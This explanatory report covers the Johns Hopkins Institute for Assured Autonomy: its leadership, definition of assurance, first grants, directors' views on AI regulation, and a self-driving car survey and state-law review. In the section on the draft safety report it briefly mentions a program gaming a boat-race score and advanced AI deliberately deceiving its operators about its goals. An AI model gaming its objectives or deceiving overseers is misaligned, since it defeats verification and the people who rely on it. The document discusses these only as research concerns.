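# The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy: policy and governance work on AI

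## What is the Institute for Assured Autonomy, and why does it work on policy?

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy (IAA) in Baltimore researches how to make autonomous and AI systems trustworthy. The university's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which works largely for the US government, and its Whiting School of Engineering run the institute jointly. It studies systems ranging from drones and self-driving cars to hospital robots and medical software. Most of its early projects were in engineering, but policy and governance is one of its three stated areas of work, and its first round of grants included research on public policy.

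### Founding and leadership

Johns Hopkins APL's press release of October 2020, *Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation’s AI and Autonomous Systems*, traced the institute to a vision by Anton Dahbura, a computer scientist at the university, and John Forte, a former APL executive. It is not entirely clear when the institute started. Cara LaPointe, an engineer and former naval officer, became co-director in January 2019, according to Donaldson's *Dr. Cara LaPointe*, a magazine interview with a short biography, but the university committed the money, $30 million, only in 2020. LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021) described it in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* as an internal investment from the university president's office.

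So the start-up money came from inside the university, not from a federal contract. The institute's ties to government run through APL. Johns Hopkins University's *Executive Director, JHU Institute for Assured Autonomy Bloomberg Distinguished Professor* (2020), the advertisement for a permanent head, describes the arrangement. The director would be an employee of the engineering school with appointments at both parent institutions, and had to be a US citizen eligible for access to classified information. The advertisement also lists APL's operating budget as over $1.9 billion, far more than the $30 million in start-up money.

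The post went to James Bellingham, who had spent more than 30 years developing small autonomous underwater vehicles. APL announced his appointment in May 2021 in *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*. LaPointe and Dahbura stayed on as directors. Bellingham also became a senior advisor in the APL sector that works on national security. By November 2021 he held a Bloomberg Distinguished Professorship at the university, according to APL's *IAA Executive Director Bellingham Joins Johns Hopkins as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor*. LaPointe has the most visible policy background of the three leaders. She worked in Washington on the navy's adoption of autonomy, and *Cara LaPointe* (2023), a biography from the US geospatial intelligence foundation USGIF, lists White House service under three administrations.

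It is less certain who runs the institute in December 2026. The latest dated evidence is the program of *Humans in an Autonomous and Robotic World* (2025), a workshop on astronauts and robots held in Washington on December 8 and 9, 2025, which lists Bellingham as executive director. The evidence for LaPointe is older, since the foundation last updated her biography in March 2023. The institute's 2025 posts on the social network Bluesky mention "IAA's Anton Dahbura" without giving a title. Those posts run to November 2025 and show that the institute was active, with regular seminars, student talks and a later round of "Challenge Grants". No public source from 2026 confirms whether the three still hold their posts, but there is no sign that the institute has closed or changed hands.

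### What "assured autonomy" means

*IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, an unfinished report from about 2021 by the researchers Wang and Englander, gives the clearest definitions. It defines an autonomous system as one that makes decisions independently or with minimal human supervision, and assurance as justified confidence that a system will perform as expected. The wording for assurance comes from a British program on the same subject, whose definition in the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* is the broader "Justified confidence in a property." Both definitions require evidence that would entitle other people to the same confidence. A manufacturer who feels sure that a car is safe but has no such evidence has not assured it, even if the car is safe.

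Assured autonomy is the work of making autonomous systems safe, secure, reliable and beneficial, and of showing that they are. LaPointe and other institute leaders wrote in 2021 that nobody could vouch that autonomous systems are always safe, secure, ethical and reliable.

The difficulty is greatest with systems that learn from data. Wang and Englander compared them with conventional software, for which engineers have a workable routine. Designers work with experts in the field to list nearly everything that could go wrong, then design around those hazards. People can understand the code well enough to analyze it, sometimes to the point of formal proof. Next, the designers test the system in realistic conditions and fix what fails. If they can't fix a problem, they narrow the conditions in which anyone may use the system. The routine is slow and expensive, but afterward users can be fairly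 confident that regulators would accept the remaining risk.

Machine learning undermines this routine at several points. The first is the list of hazards, which can no longer be complete. An aircraft autopilot works in open air and around runways, while a self-driving car meets other vehicles and more odd situations on city streets than any group of experts can list. Learning algorithms also search a huge range of possible solutions and sometimes settle on one their designers never imagined. Wang and Englander give the example of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professional observers took one of the program's moves for a coding error, but AlphaGo went on to win.

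Analysis is also difficult, because the models are too complex for a person to read through and understand. Some systems keep learning after release, so the system in use is no longer quite the one engineers tested. When several such systems interact with each other and with people, they can produce behavior that no test of a single system would reveal. The two researchers expected very advanced AI to make all of these problems harder.

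LaPointe describes the same problem in terms of the safe operating envelope, the range of conditions within which a system is known to behave safely. She told Donaldson that engineers often cannot predict where a learning system's envelope will lie, because there are "edge cases that we don't always know exist". Her example is a system trained on data from the Caribbean and then deployed in the Arctic. Good results in the Caribbean are poor evidence of how the system will behave in the Arctic.

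This affects policy as well as engineering. Under the old routine, regulators could judge a list of hazards, a set of test results and a limit on use. If developers cannot complete the list or determine the limit, regulators cannot simply ask for the same documents.

### The three areas of work, and the reason for the policy one

The institute divides its work into three "pillars": technology, ecosystem, and policy and governance. The technology pillar covers how to make autonomous machines reliable and able to withstand attack. The ecosystem pillar covers what happens when many autonomous systems share roads, airspace or hospitals with people and older equipment. In policy and governance, Johns Hopkins University wanted the institute to lead discussion so that policy would evolve along with the technology.

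LaPointe and colleagues gave a fuller reason. They wrote that people worry about these systems and want to know that the systems will behave legally, ethically, fairly and transparently. Good policy guards against harm and creates an environment "hospitable to emerging autonomous technologies". It also lets a community write its norms and priorities into a system's requirements.

That last argument is the strongest because it follows from the definition of assurance. If assurance means confidence that a system will perform as expected, someone has to decide what to expect. Engineers can measure how often a delivery robot brushes past pedestrians, but they can't determine from that measurement alone how often is acceptable. Wang and Englander made a related argument in their draft, which lists tasks that remain after the technical ones: setting requirements, checking that organizations meet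 them, deciding who is legally accountable for a failure, and keeping competitors from cutting corners.

The institute also works on policy partly because it wants a hospitable environment for autonomous systems. The 2021 article opens with a story about a Baltimore police officer in 2035, surrounded by helpful machines, and then describes how the day could have gone wrong. A drone smashes through a child's window, an automatic locking system traps victims in a station with a gunman, and the public is so distrustful that none of the products ever reach the market. LaPointe made the same point about distrust to Donaldson: "These systems will never be used if people don't trust them." The institute therefore sees public distrust as an obstacle to a technology it supports, as well as a warning. That is a legitimate reason to work on policy, and LaPointe insists that the systems must deserve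 the trust, but it doesn't start from the question of whether a city should have such machines at all.

### The first ten projects

The first grants are the easiest way to judge how much policy work this produced. The institute called for proposals from across the university, and ten two-year projects began in early 2020 with a total of $6.5 million, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society*. The average was $650,000 per project, but the announcement doesn't give individual amounts. The table combines the announcement's descriptions of the projects with the areas to which LaPointe and colleagues assigned them.

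| Project | Area | What the researchers set out to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying Factors to Explain the Behavior of Deep Learning Systems | Technology | Find ways to explain an AI system's decisions to people |
| Regression Analysis for Autonomy Performance Comparison | Technology | Check that new versions of software do not bring new failures |
| Verified Assured Learning for Unmanned Embedded Systems | Technology | Verify the safety of unmanned vehicles that learn and adapt |
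| Physical Domain Adversarial Machine Learning | Technology | Make image recognition resist physical tampering and blocked views |
| Risk-Sensitive Adversarial Learning | Technology | Train systems that take human attitudes to risk into account |
| Runtime Assurance of Distributed Intelligent Control Systems | Ecosystem | Monitor AI traffic control and switch to a safe controller when it nears failure |
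| Assuring Autonomous Airspace Operations | Ecosystem | Simulate and test traffic management for low-flying drones |
| Assured Autonomous Vehicle Policy | Policy and governance | Create a policy framework for self-driving vehicles |
| Fairness and Privacy Attacks in AI for Healthcare and Automotive Systems | Policy and governance | Write algorithms that protect fairness and privacy |
| Socially Aware Robot Navigation in Human Environments | Policy and governance | Build robots that respect social and physical boundaries indoors |

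Three of the ten projects carry the policy label, but only the vehicle project had public policy as its main product. Its researchers planned to simulate traffic and policies in a Baltimore community, survey public opinion, and build a policy framework from the results. It was also the only project with lead researchers from outside the institute's two parent organizations. Johnathon Ehsani and Jeff Michael came from the university's Bloomberg School of Public Health.

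The fairness and privacy project was computer science. Its team generated medical images to improve diagnosis for underrepresented groups of patients, and worked on removing sensitive information from data sets while keeping them useful for research. The team treated the US health privacy statute as a constraint and did not propose to change it. The navigation project is harder to classify. Its researchers were mainly building robots for offices and hospitals, but they also simulated public policy options and compared the effects on robots, pedestrians and social norms. The airspace project did not carry the policy label, but its team promised recommendations on policy and safety standards for drones.

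The label makes more sense given the goal LaPointe and colleagues attached to it, that systems be "ethical and beneficial". An algorithm that treats patients fairly fits that goal but isn't policy in the ordinary sense. LaPointe and colleagues also warned that projects may cross categories. Even so, counting three of the ten projects as policy overestimates how much the institute first spent on questions for legislators and regulators.

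### Who speaks for the institute

Several kinds of people talk about AI policy under the Johns Hopkins name, with differing authority. The sources closest to an institutional position are mission statements, official announcements, and the 2021 article that both co-directors and the research director, David Silberberg, signed.

In early 2025, Dahbura told a television news service that AI development is "definitely an arms race of sorts". The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy shared the remark on its Bluesky account, but it was a director's comment to a reporter, and the institute did not adopt it as a policy. Research findings likewise belong to the researchers who made them. The institute paid for the vehicle policy project, but a grant does not commit it to the team's conclusions. The draft by Wang and Englander is harder to classify. It bears the institute's name on every page,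 and its intended readers include policymakers and the institute's own leadership. But Wang was one of the grantees, and the draft's outline of the later sections is marked as tentative. The draft is therefore good evidence of how researchers at the institute were thinking, but weaker evidence of the institute's own position.

It is easy to mistake the views of other Johns Hopkins scholars for the institute's. For example, in June 2026 Gillian Hadfield, the university's Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance, endorsed a bipartisan bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). As Hadfield describes the bill, developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to licensed private verifiers. A federal body, CAISI, would set the acceptable level of risk with help from other agencies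 and outside experts. The verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year, and if one of them found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Hadfield also responds to the objection that the government could simply pay CAISI to run the tests. She argues that adequate tests do not exist yet, and that a market for verification would attract the money and talent to invent them.

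Hadfield's support for the bill is not evidence that the institute supports it, although all of this is close to the institute's subject and she holds the same kind of named professorship as Bellingham. She signed the piece as a professor, and the organization she mentions as her own is Fathom, with which she developed the idea of private verifiers. The affiliations at the top of the biography on her website include the School of Government and Policy and the Whiting School of Engineering, but not the institute. The Whiting School co-runs the institute, but she shares that link with the rest of the engineering faculty.

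## How does the institute think AI should be made safe and accountable?

The institute does not appear to have published a plan for regulating AI. Its fullest public argument is the 2021 article in APL's technical journal by LaPointe, Dahbura, Silberberg and Amber Mills, an APL engineer. The unfinished safety report adds a little on governance, and LaPointe and Dahbura have said more in interviews. All of these sources include calls for rules as well as better engineering, but little detail about who should write the rules or who should pay when a system fails.

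### Four requirements and the case against piecemeal fixes

LaPointe and colleagues wrote that no technological "pixie dust" will make these systems trustworthy, so engineers have to find new ways of building them. They then set four requirements.

An autonomous system must be safe and reliable in the open world, which is hard when engineers cannot explain a learned model or tell where it will stop working well. It must also be secure against attackers, who could disable it with a cyberattack or make a car misread a stop sign by adding a few harmless-looking marks. It must behave predictably among people, other machines and older equipment, and people must be able to understand its actions and override them. It must also be ethical and benefit everyone, including the most vulnerable.

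Engineers can test much of a machine's safety and security in isolation, but its predictability and social benefit depend on its surroundings. A robot that behaves well on an empty sidewalk may confuse a crowd. Requirements can also conflict. For example, an override switch makes a machine safer around people but gives attackers another target.

This is roughly why LaPointe and colleagues opposed dealing with the problems one at a time. They called the current approach "incremental and largely piecemeal" and argued that it would never deliver the benefits expected of autonomy. In their view, people have to understand how the technology, its surroundings and policy affect each other.

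The argument is plausible, but the article gives no example of a piecemeal fix that failed. A city that must decide this year whether to allow delivery robots also can't wait for a theory of how everything interacts. The institute's own first grants went to ten teams working on separate problems. The plan was to combine the resulting tools later, in demonstrations on vehicles, safe cities and health care.

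Besides setting guardrails, policy in this scheme turns a community's norms into design requirements. The article covers that step in one sentence. Suppose a hospital's staff agree that robots must never delay a patient on a stretcher. Engineers can't test that norm until someone turns it into a requirement, perhaps that a robot must clear a corridor within three seconds of detecting a stretcher. They can then design for that limit, test the robot and show other people the results. The requirement also makes it possible to hold the developer to account if the robot doesn't meet it.

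### Baltimore in 2035, twice

The article's fictional police officer, Jake Lawton, wakes to find that a drone has delivered a parcel overnight. Nobody ordered the contents, but they match the family's shopping history and online profiles. Jake takes pills that manage his blood pressure and send data to his medical records, and an autonomous bus collects his children.

Then an alert reports an active shooter at Baltimore's Penn Station. Jake's self-driving squad car takes the fastest route while civilian vehicles move out of its way. Security cameras with facial recognition have already picked out two shooters and three possible victims, and automatic locks confine the shooters to one part of the station. Drones search for the wounded. Officers and machines that have trained together as a team corner the gunmen, and the trains start running again.

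LaPointe and colleagues then asked what would happen if the same day went wrong. They did not assign blame for any of the failures, so the second and third columns below are an interpretation.

| What goes wrong | Requirement at stake | Who might have to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery drone mistakes a window for the porch and smashes through it | Safety and reliability | The delivery company, or the drone's maker if its vision system was faulty |
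| The drone drops the box on the family's cat | Safety and reliability | The same companies, though few people would sue |
| Criminals buy the data from the pills to steal Jake's identity and disrupt the police | Security | The criminals, and the company that held the data if it protected them badly |
| Jake forgets that his blood pressure device has expired, and it gives wrong readings | Predictability among people | Jake, unless the maker could easily have added a warning |
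| The squad car drives to the wrong place | Safety and reliability | The police department, the software supplier or whoever supplied the location |
| The locking system traps victims with the gunman | Predictability among people | The station, the police, the maker or the officials who approved the system |
| The public trusts none of these products, so they never launch | All four | Nobody in particular |

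The lock, the hardest case, closes doors around people in both versions of the story, based on an AI system's reading of images and sensor data. Somebody had to decide how certain the system must be before it closes a door, and whether an officer on the scene can open it again. If the city never decided, the maker's engineers did when they chose a setting. After the deaths, the maker could point out that the lock met its specification. The police could reply that they relied on the lock, and the station could say that it bought an approved product.

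If the city set a requirement in advance, a court could compare what happened with that requirement. This is the best argument for the institute's view of policy, although LaPointe and colleagues did not state it explicitly.

The successful version also raises questions that the article doesn't address. The cameras use facial recognition in a public station, and a retailer knows the family well enough to ship goods it guesses they want. The article calls for privacy in general terms, but a resident who objects to facial recognition would not consider the good version of the day a success, and better engineering wouldn't settle that disagreement.

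### Governance in the draft report

Wang and Englander addressed accountability more directly in their draft, but only briefly. They finished an overview and part of a technical section, but the chapters on governance and longer-term risks are only headings. The draft's position on governance is therefore limited to a paragraph and a few scattered sentences, with no specific recommendations.

That paragraph covers setting requirements, verifying compliance, assigning legal responsibility and stopping competitors from cutting corners. The two researchers wanted formal ways to verify organizations as well as applications, which matters because a company's product can pass a test even if the company has careless procedures for the next update. They also thought preventing corner-cutting and broken commitments would probably require new institutions.

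The 2021 article doesn't make the point about competition. It mentions that organizations are racing ahead but proposes nothing to slow them. In the Penn Station story, a lock maker that tests for a year could lose the contract to one that tests for a month. A careful company can't fix that alone, so the checks have to apply to its rivals too.

The draft's one finished technical chapter, by Englander, is also relevant to policy. It concerns systems that meet the goal their designers wrote down but not the one they intended. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. The program never finished the race because it could keep collecting points by circling through the same markers.

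A more serious example is the Google software that labeled some Black people as gorillas in 2015. According to Englander, part of the problem was that the designers had aimed for good average accuracy across all categories and had not given priority to identifying people correctly. Almost everyone would agree that this mistake is far worse than confusing two breeds of dog, but the algorithm had not been given that information.

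Both examples suggest that policy cannot easily turn norms into requirements. Designers can leave a norm out, as at Google, or write down a poor substitute for it, as in the boat race. Regulators who set a test face the same risk, since a developer may learn to pass the test without making the system safer. For example, a hospital robot could meet the three-second rule by never entering busy corridors.

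The draft is more speculative about the longer term. Wang and Englander wrote that very advanced AI may call for "new forms of international governance and cooperation", but they named no treaty or organization. Englander added that such systems might deliberately fool their operators into thinking they share the operators' goals. That would be a problem for any verification scheme, because good behavior in a test would no longer be good evidence of a system's goals.

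### LaPointe on certification, tools and values

According to *A question of trust* (Donaldson, 2023), the institute's work could eventually lead to standards like those that keep certified aircraft safe. LaPointe cautioned that a lot of fundamental research has to come first, because engineers often cannot predict the conditions in which a learning system will operate safely.

She also told Donaldson that "there is no silver bullet". Developers need different tools at each stage of a system's life. At the start they have to decide, for example, whether people must be able to follow the system's reasoning. During development they need to check whether someone has poisoned the data or a sensor is failing. Once the system is in use, they need monitors to watch it and governors to limit what it can do.

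LaPointe explained the need for those last tools in an undated interview for Inside Unmanned Systems' *Five Good Questions*. Engineers will never remove all the risk in advance, and AI systems can fail catastrophically instead of getting worse gradually. A certificate issued before release could therefore never be enough, even after the research LaPointe wants.

Her main claim about ethics is that "there are always values built into technology". Developers can build them in on purpose or by accident, and she considers accident the worst case because the developers then don't know what they have built. Her teams have looked for bias in facial recognition and for age or gender bias in health data. She told Donaldson that most ethical frameworks for AI are less about particular values than about engineering principles for reaching ethical outcomes. Such frameworks don't settle who chooses the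 values.

LaPointe gave an example from Fiji. As a student, she studied what happened on the island of Yadua when motorboats gave people easy access to the main islands. The subsistence economy began turning into a cash economy, which disrupted traditional ways of managing shared resources. Nothing in her account suggests that the boats were faulty. An engineer who checked only whether they were safe and reliable would have missed their largest effect, which was on governance.

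### What the directors have said about regulation

None of the three directors appears to have published a signed op-ed on AI regulation. Bellingham's book, *How Are Marine Robots Shaping Our Future?*, which the institute promoted on Bluesky in late 2025, is about marine robots.

The closest thing to an op-ed is an interview with Dahbura in WMAR-2 News' *After AI 10-year moratorium is scrapped from Big Beautiful Bill*, an undated report evidently from 2025. The scrapped measure would have stopped US states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Dahbura accepted part of the case for it, that a company operating nationwide may have to change its software from state to state. But the federal government had offered no plan of its own, so Dahbura didn't think it made sense to tell the states to stop and undo what they had done.

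Dahbura also thought that lawmakers had fallen behind. He asked, "Could an autonomous robot arrest someone, for example?" and wanted such questions discussed constantly at the national level. He told WMAR-2 News that facial recognition can be used to put a crowd under surveillance or to spot a person in medical distress. He called this "a fine line" but didn't propose where to draw it. His comments amount to a case against blocking state laws without replacing them, and perhaps a preference for national rules, but they don't cover what those rules should require.

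### Do standards have to wait for research?

LaPointe thinks research must come before aircraft-style standards, but companies are already releasing these systems. If the research takes 20 years, the public may live with products that no adequate standard covers for that long.

*A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023), from MITRE, which runs federally funded research centers, defines AI assurance in almost the same terms as the institute, as a process that gives "justified confidence" in a system. But it recommends an alternative approach that starts with existing guidance and regulators. Regulated industries would plan how to apply the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Existing regulators would extend their own rules, so that the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, would cover medical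 software that uses AI. Charles Clancy, who co-wrote the paper, repeated its main proposals in a Federal Times op-ed, *A sensible approach to AI regulation* (2023).

MITRE also wants any AI regulation to require an "assurance case" before deployment. This document contains explicit claims about what the system will do and within what limits, evidence for those claims, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. For the lock at Penn Station, one claim might be that an officer can always open a door within two seconds, with evidence from drills and simulations. The argument would have to cover why those drills resemble a real attack and what happens if the power fails.

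An assurance case partly avoids LaPointe's difficulty, because the developer does not have to know how the system will behave everywhere. In MITRE's example, the case for a machine learning system describes how well it should perform on a certain kind of data, and how it will detect other data and raise an alert. A system trained in the Caribbean would not have to work in the Arctic, as long as it could detect that it had left the Caribbean. Researchers have not fully solved the problem of detecting unfamiliar data either, but it is narrower than predicting every failure.

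The White House has also gone ahead without waiting, and on December 3, 2026, it announced dates for safety measures that its AI task force had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will set up its own safety team and hire an outside auditor before the end of the year. By January 31, 2027, the companies will have minimum standards for their internal controls, which are meant, among other things, to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

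The institute's side has a good reply, which the timetable partly supports. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, which are internal to the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures, but not that a model is safe if nobody knows how to measure its safe operating envelope.

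The same objection applies to assurance cases. MITRE concedes that AI components may bring "largely unexplored" vulnerabilities and that AI software lacks testing standards. A developer can fill in all three parts of the document and still have weak evidence. If the public then mistakes the document for something like an aircraft certificate, it will trust the system more than it should, and a bad accident could destroy that trust, which LaPointe has good reason to worry about.

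But the reply is an objection only to certificates of safety, and LaPointe did not claim that every standard must wait. In the same interview she described the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which APL and the US government had already built. It runs an autonomous vehicle through simulations to search for the boundaries at which the vehicle's behavior changes. According to Donaldson, testers have used it to check whether uncrewed boats comply with collision regulations. So regulators could already require compliance with a sector's existing rules, monitoring in use, a working override, and records of who decided what. They can't yet set a general pass mark that proves a learning system safe.

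Dahbura objects that the ban on state laws makes no sense while nothing replaces them. By the same reasoning, it makes little sense to delay basic duties until the science is complete.

Research and regulation may also help each other. Hadfield, who does not speak for the institute, made this part of her case for private verifiers in the Washington Examiner. Tens of billions of dollars go into building AI, she wrote, and "a rounding error goes into overseeing it". Paying verifiers would bring money into oversight, but it would produce better tests only if developers could not choose the most lenient verifier. Wang and Englander wanted new institutions to prevent such corner-cutting.

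## What did its research on self-driving vehicle policy find?

The institute's vehicle policy project set out to test rules for self-driving cars in simulation, but its team does not appear to have published any simulation results. The team's clearest published finding comes from a national survey, in which about twice as many Americans supported self-driving cars after reading that the cars could give cheap rides to people who have trouble getting around. Two of the project's leaders also helped write a review of state laws.

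It is uncertain whether the institute's grant paid for either paper. The survey probably belongs to the Assured Autonomous Vehicle Policy project, because all four project leaders (Johnathon Ehsani, Takeru Igusa, Jeffrey Michael and Joshua Mueller) co-wrote the survey paper and had promised to study public opinion. The survey also ran in May and June 2022, about when the two-year grants ended. The law review's link to the project is weaker, because Ehsani and Michael were the only project leaders who co-wrote it, with five colleagues from the School of Public Health.

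### How a simulation connects a rule to a result

According to Johns Hopkins APL, the project began out of concern that negative public perceptions and a lack of acceptable policies threatened the deployment of self-driving vehicles. In response, LaPointe and colleagues proposed a policy-making framework "verified by simulation", in which technology and policy would develop at the same time.

Usually companies build a vehicle first and legislators respond. Under this plan, officials could test a rule in a simulated Baltimore neighborhood before either the rule or the vehicle was final. Suppose the city wants driverless shuttles to stop at the door of any passenger who can't walk far. If the simulated shuttles block a narrow street, officials could limit the rule to wider streets, or engineers could design a smaller shuttle and run the simulation again. A Cornell group, Sandhaus, Ju and Yang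 (2023), also brought a version of this idea to a workshop on designing technology and policy together, in *Towards Prototyping Driverless Vehicle Behaviors, City Design, and Policies Simultaneously*.

*Integrated Agent-based Microsimulation Framework for Examining Impacts of Mobility-oriented Policies* (2020), a study of Hasselt and Bologna by other researchers, shows how this kind of simulation works. The model represents residents as separate "agents" who make trips and choose how to travel. The researchers first simulated existing conditions as a base case, adjusting it until the traffic roughly matched real counts. Then they changed one policy at a time, such as restricting cars or running buses more often, and compared each result with the base case.

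Restricting cars reduced traffic more than adding buses did. Better bus service also drew some people off their bicycles, which the researchers considered undesirable. Simulating a policy is useful because it can reveal side effects like this, which are easy to miss on paper. But the base cases had an error of 0.15 to 0.3 compared with the real counts. Some of that error will cancel out when researchers compare two runs of the same model, but a predicted change of a few percent still deserves caution.

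Self-driving cars make the task harder because the researchers also have to assume how many people will use them and how often the cars will crash. In the following table, which uses invented numbers, residents of a neighborhood travel 100 million miles a year by car, and human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles.

| Assumption about driverless cars | Human-driven miles (millions) | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes a year |
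|---|---|---|---|
| None in use | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| They take 20% of the miles and crash half as often | 80 | 20 | 180 |
| They take 5% of the miles and crash half as often | 95 | 5 | 195 |
| They take 20% of the miles and crash 20% more often | 80 | 20 | 208 |
| They take 20% of the miles, crash half as often, and cheap rides add 10 million miles of new trips | 80 | 30 | 190 |

The same policy could therefore prevent 20 injury crashes or cause eight, depending on the crash rate the modeler chose. The last row is particularly relevant to the Johns Hopkins team. If a city gives rides to people who used to stay at home, travel will increase, and there will be more crashes than in the second row. The policy may still be a good one, but a simulation that reported only crashes would include these new trips, the policy's main benefit, only as a source of crashes.

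These assumptions can be wrong even if a simulation of Baltimore matches today's traffic. Maryland requires a licensed driver in every vehicle under test, so Baltimore has no driverless service to measure. Researchers could now use data from cities where driverless taxis operate, such as Phoenix and San Francisco, but roads and riders there may differ.

The team's plan partly allowed for this. The new tools were supposed to show policymakers and the public the potential harms of self-driving cars as well as the benefits. The surveys could have provided some evidence about who would accept the cars, but neither the tools nor the surveys would have supplied a crash rate.

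### A survey in which support doubled

In *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Ehsani, Michael and colleagues thought that self-driving vehicles could reduce deaths on US roads, where crashes killed an estimated 42,915 people in 2021. But proving this on public roads might take hundreds of millions or even billions of miles of driving, and possibly decades. The team concluded that, without standard safety benchmarks, public support may have to come from benefits other than safety. Ehsani, Michael and Igusa had made a similar case in a 2019 article, before the institute's grants began.

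To test the idea, the team surveyed 2,265 US adults by telephone and online, using a panel that the research organization NORC designed to represent the adult population. The team first asked whether people would support or oppose fully automated self-driving cars on their own community's streets. It then explained that, because the cars have no driver, older adults who can't drive, people from lower-income households and people with impaired vision might be able to ride free or very cheaply. Respondents, who couldn't go back and change their first answer, were then asked the question again for each of these groups, imagining that the cars were widely used to serve that group.

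| Question | Strongly or somewhat support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 26.4% | 24.0–29.0% |
| Cars widely serve older adults | 49.7% | 46.7–52.7% |
| Cars widely serve people with lower incomes | 50.5% | 47.4–53.5% |
| Cars widely serve people with impaired vision | 54.3% | 51.3–57.3% |

About 26.4% of adults supported self-driving cars at first, and 54.3% did when they imagined the cars serving people with impaired vision. That gain of 27.9 percentage points is far too large to be due to sampling error.

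The team also wrote that support grew to a majority of respondents, but the evidence for that is weaker. Only the interval for impaired vision lies entirely above 50%. The estimate for older adults is slightly below half, and the interval for people with lower incomes runs from 47.4% to 53.5%, so "about half" would be a safer description of both.

The exact gain is uncertain. The researchers removed 211 people who already strongly supported the cars from the analysis of changed views, because they could not become any more supportive. The paper does not make clear whether the later percentages also leave them out. If so, support across the whole sample was probably higher than the table shows, since most of the 211 would presumably have remained in favor. But removing them would also hide any whose support fell.

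A bigger problem is that everyone read the same favorable statement. The team could have given half the sample a neutral paragraph, or one that mentioned drawbacks, and compared the answers. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether people changed their minds or felt it would be unkind to oppose cars that would take blind people to the doctor. The question also asked people to assume that the cars would provide these rides, which depends on companies and regulators.

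The team compared attitudes in its sample with those in older polls. In this sample, 48.3% thought the cars would not be safe, close to the 50% in a 2018 Deloitte survey. But only 34.6% said they would never use a self-driving car even after government regulators certified it, compared with 52% in a Gallup poll. Ehsani and colleagues called the attitudes in their sample comparable to those in earlier work, which overstates the similarity given the large gap with Gallup.

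The most important limit for an institute concerned with assurance is that the statement contained no evidence about safety. Someone who moved from opposition to support after reading it had learned of a possible benefit, but had no better reason to think that the car would stop for a pedestrian. Accepting more risk for a larger benefit can be reasonable, but it isn't the same as having assurance that the car is safe. The team also suggested that emphasizing social benefits would make public opinion more resilient after inevitable accidents. The survey didn't test this, which would have required telling people about an accident and then asking them again.

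The team's recommendations are better than a publicity campaign because they would make the statement's promise at least partly true. State and city regulators could require companies to reserve a share of trips for people who have trouble getting around. Companies could offer riders help getting to and through the door, since a driverless car has nobody to carry a bag or fasten a seat belt. The team also wanted officials to consult underserved neighborhoods, examine their streets, and make sure companies test the vehicles there.

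Ehsani and colleagues called for large demonstration projects as well, mainly to build public trust. These projects could also provide measured ridership and crash rates, which the survey and simulations lack. The proposals fit Ehsani's wider view, reported in PAVE's *Profile*, that well-planned deployment could help with access to food and health care. PAVE promotes public discussion of automated vehicles and has Ehsani on its academic advisory council.

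### What state laws cover, and what a count of them can show

Few jurisdictions required companies to reserve trips in this way when the team wrote. The team based this on an earlier review by Ehsani, Hellinger and colleagues, *State Laws for Autonomous Vehicle Safety, Equity, and Insurance* (2022), which found relevant laws in 30 states. Most of those states had only one or two, and many of the laws concerned safety or insurance. The review cited a national database of state legislation, last accessed in May 2021, so the count probably describes the law at about that time.

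A count of laws can show where states have acted, but not whether the laws work. A state with strict rules might have few driverless crashes because the rules are good, or because they kept the cars off the road. To judge a minimum insurance requirement, researchers would need to know how often crash damage exceeds it. The paper concluded that states need data on how effective these laws are before they can develop policy further.

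The number of states with rules has probably grown since, although researchers count them differently. *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lists specific laws, regulations or policies in 36 states as of July 2026. Companies may deploy at least some vehicles in 28 of these states, although Louisiana's rules cover only commercial vehicles and Virginia's cover only a pilot program for trucks that protect road work zones. The other eight, including Maryland, allow only testing. The table lists no specific rules for the remaining 14 states.

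In the same month, Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a report from Connecticut's legislative research office, found liability coverage requirements alone in 38 states, more than the IIHS table lists for rules of any kind. The totals differ partly because Smith included executive orders and guidance from state departments. Smith counts Illinois and Minnesota because of executive orders on testing, while the IIHS table lists no rules for either state. The sources also differ on Georgia. IIHS records the state as requiring the same coverage as for ordinary vehicles, but Smith reports that fully autonomous vehicles need the higher coverage of a commercial limousine. The rise from 30 states to 36 or 38 is therefore only rough evidence of new lawmaking.

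In 2025, lawmakers in 25 states introduced 67 bills on autonomous vehicles, according to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules in place* (2025). By August, Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia had enacted legislation.

### Which of the team's concerns the law has taken up

More states have acted on insurance than on any other issue, but their requirements vary widely. Smith found that 19 states require the same coverage for self-driving cars as for others. In Arizona, the minimum is $25,000 for one injured person and $50,000 for everyone injured in a crash. California requires at least $5 million. If a driverless taxi injures one passenger and the damages come to $300,000, California's minimum would cover all of it, while Arizona's would leave $275,000 for the company to pay or the passenger to sue for. Many companies may carry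 more insurance than the law requires.

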